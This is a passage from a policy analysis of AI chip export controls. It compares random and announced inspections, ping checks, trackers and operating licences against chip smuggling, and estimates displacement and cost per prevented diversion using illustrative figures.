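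Surprise inspections can, however, deter fewer operators than announced ones. Suppose auditors can visit ten of a region's 100 data centres each year, and a visit always reveals missing chips. If the auditors publish a list of the ten, the other 90 operators know they are safe for the year. If the auditors instead choose at random and give no notice, all 100 face a 10 percent risk. When the penalty is 20 times what an operator could gain from diverting chips, any risk above 5 percent makes diversion unprofitable on average, so random visits deter all 100 operators and the published list deters ten. When the penalty is only five times the gain, the risk must exceed 20 percent to deter an operator, so random visits deter nobody, while the published list still deters ten.

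Random inspections therefore work best where penalties are heavy or inspectors can visit often. Avellar and Grunewald recommend on-site visits for high-risk exports rather than as a routine check. Auditors could keep each operator's risk of inspection high by drawing their random sample from those exports.

### How the proposals compare

The last column of this table is a judgement based on evidence about car theft and customs. Nobody has measured displacement for any of these measures.

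| Measure | What smugglers would know | Coverage | After a failed check | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping checks under the Act | Which chips have them | New exports of covered chips | A report to BIS, if Commerce requires it | High at first, to older chips and rentals, then lower |
| Company statements under the Act | That the company supplies the evidence | Chips under a reliable company's continuous control | A report to BIS, if Commerce requires it | Low, because smugglers have less reason to change |
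| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Which kind of customer must use it | Neoclouds outside the United States | No announced penalty, but Nvidia could stop sales | High, to other kinds of buyer |
| Secret trackers | That some shipments have them | Selected shipments | Investigation and perhaps seizure | Low between shipments, some to rentals |
| Announced inspections | Which sites, and when | Sites on the schedule | Investigation | High, to other sites |
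| Random inspections | That any listed site could be next | Every listed site | Investigation | Low between listed sites, some to unlisted ones and rentals |
| Foster's operating licence | Which chips need it | Advanced GPUs | The chip can't connect | High, to older chips, rentals and Chinese chips |

Low displacement can be a sign that a measure prevents little smuggling, which may be true of company statements. Foster's licence could displace a lot of smuggling because it would make a smuggled chip nearly worthless, so buyers would have to look elsewhere.

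Regulators can also combine these measures. CSET proposes first letting companies use any method that meets its four criteria, so that industry can test several. After a trial period, BIS would decide whether to require particular methods. With ping checks on every covered chip and random visits to some of the sites, smugglers would face both a visible risk and an unpredictable one.

### What 100 prevented diversions are worth

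Suppose tracking prevents 100 diversions a year, of one server each, and costs $12.5 million a year to run. The number of diversions and the displacement rates below are invented. The $12.5 million is the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range for the landmark servers and doesn't include the cost of investigators.

| Diversions that reappear elsewhere | Net diversions prevented | Cost of each | Net loss of computing power if the replacements are a third as powerful |
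|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 82 | $152,000 | 94 percent |
| 50 | 50 | $250,000 | 83 percent |
| 90 | 10 | $1.25 million | 70 percent |

With 90 percent displacement, the government would pay more to prevent each diversion than the $850,000 that sellers in China were asking for a server with eight H200s. But even then, buyers could be much worse off if they had to replace new chips with the same number of old ones, as the last column shows. If they rented equally powerful chips instead, they would lose only 10 percent of the computing power.

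A measure with a lower displacement rate also isn't necessarily better. If secret trackers prevented 20 diversions and displaced none, the net gain would be 20, while a public rule that prevented 100 and displaced half of them would have a net gain of 50.

The 18 percent in the first row is the Mexican figure, which would be a poor forecast for chips. It is based on 22 extra thefts a year, leaves out any thefts that moved to other car models, and reflects the alternatives that Mexican thieves had.

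Chip smugglers and their customers have different alternatives from car thieves. Interchangeable chips, rented computing and buyers with public money would tend to push the displacement rate above 18 percent. Worldwide coverage and a limited supply of older chips would push it down, though probably by less in the first few years.

Russia's trade under sanctions is a closer match for AI chips than Mexican car theft is. Rerouting and local replacements made up for about half of Russia's lost imports, so half is a more sensible first guess for chips than 18 percent, though a very uncertain one. It could be too low for the chips that buyers want most, because Russia's semiconductor imports roughly doubled under the controls.
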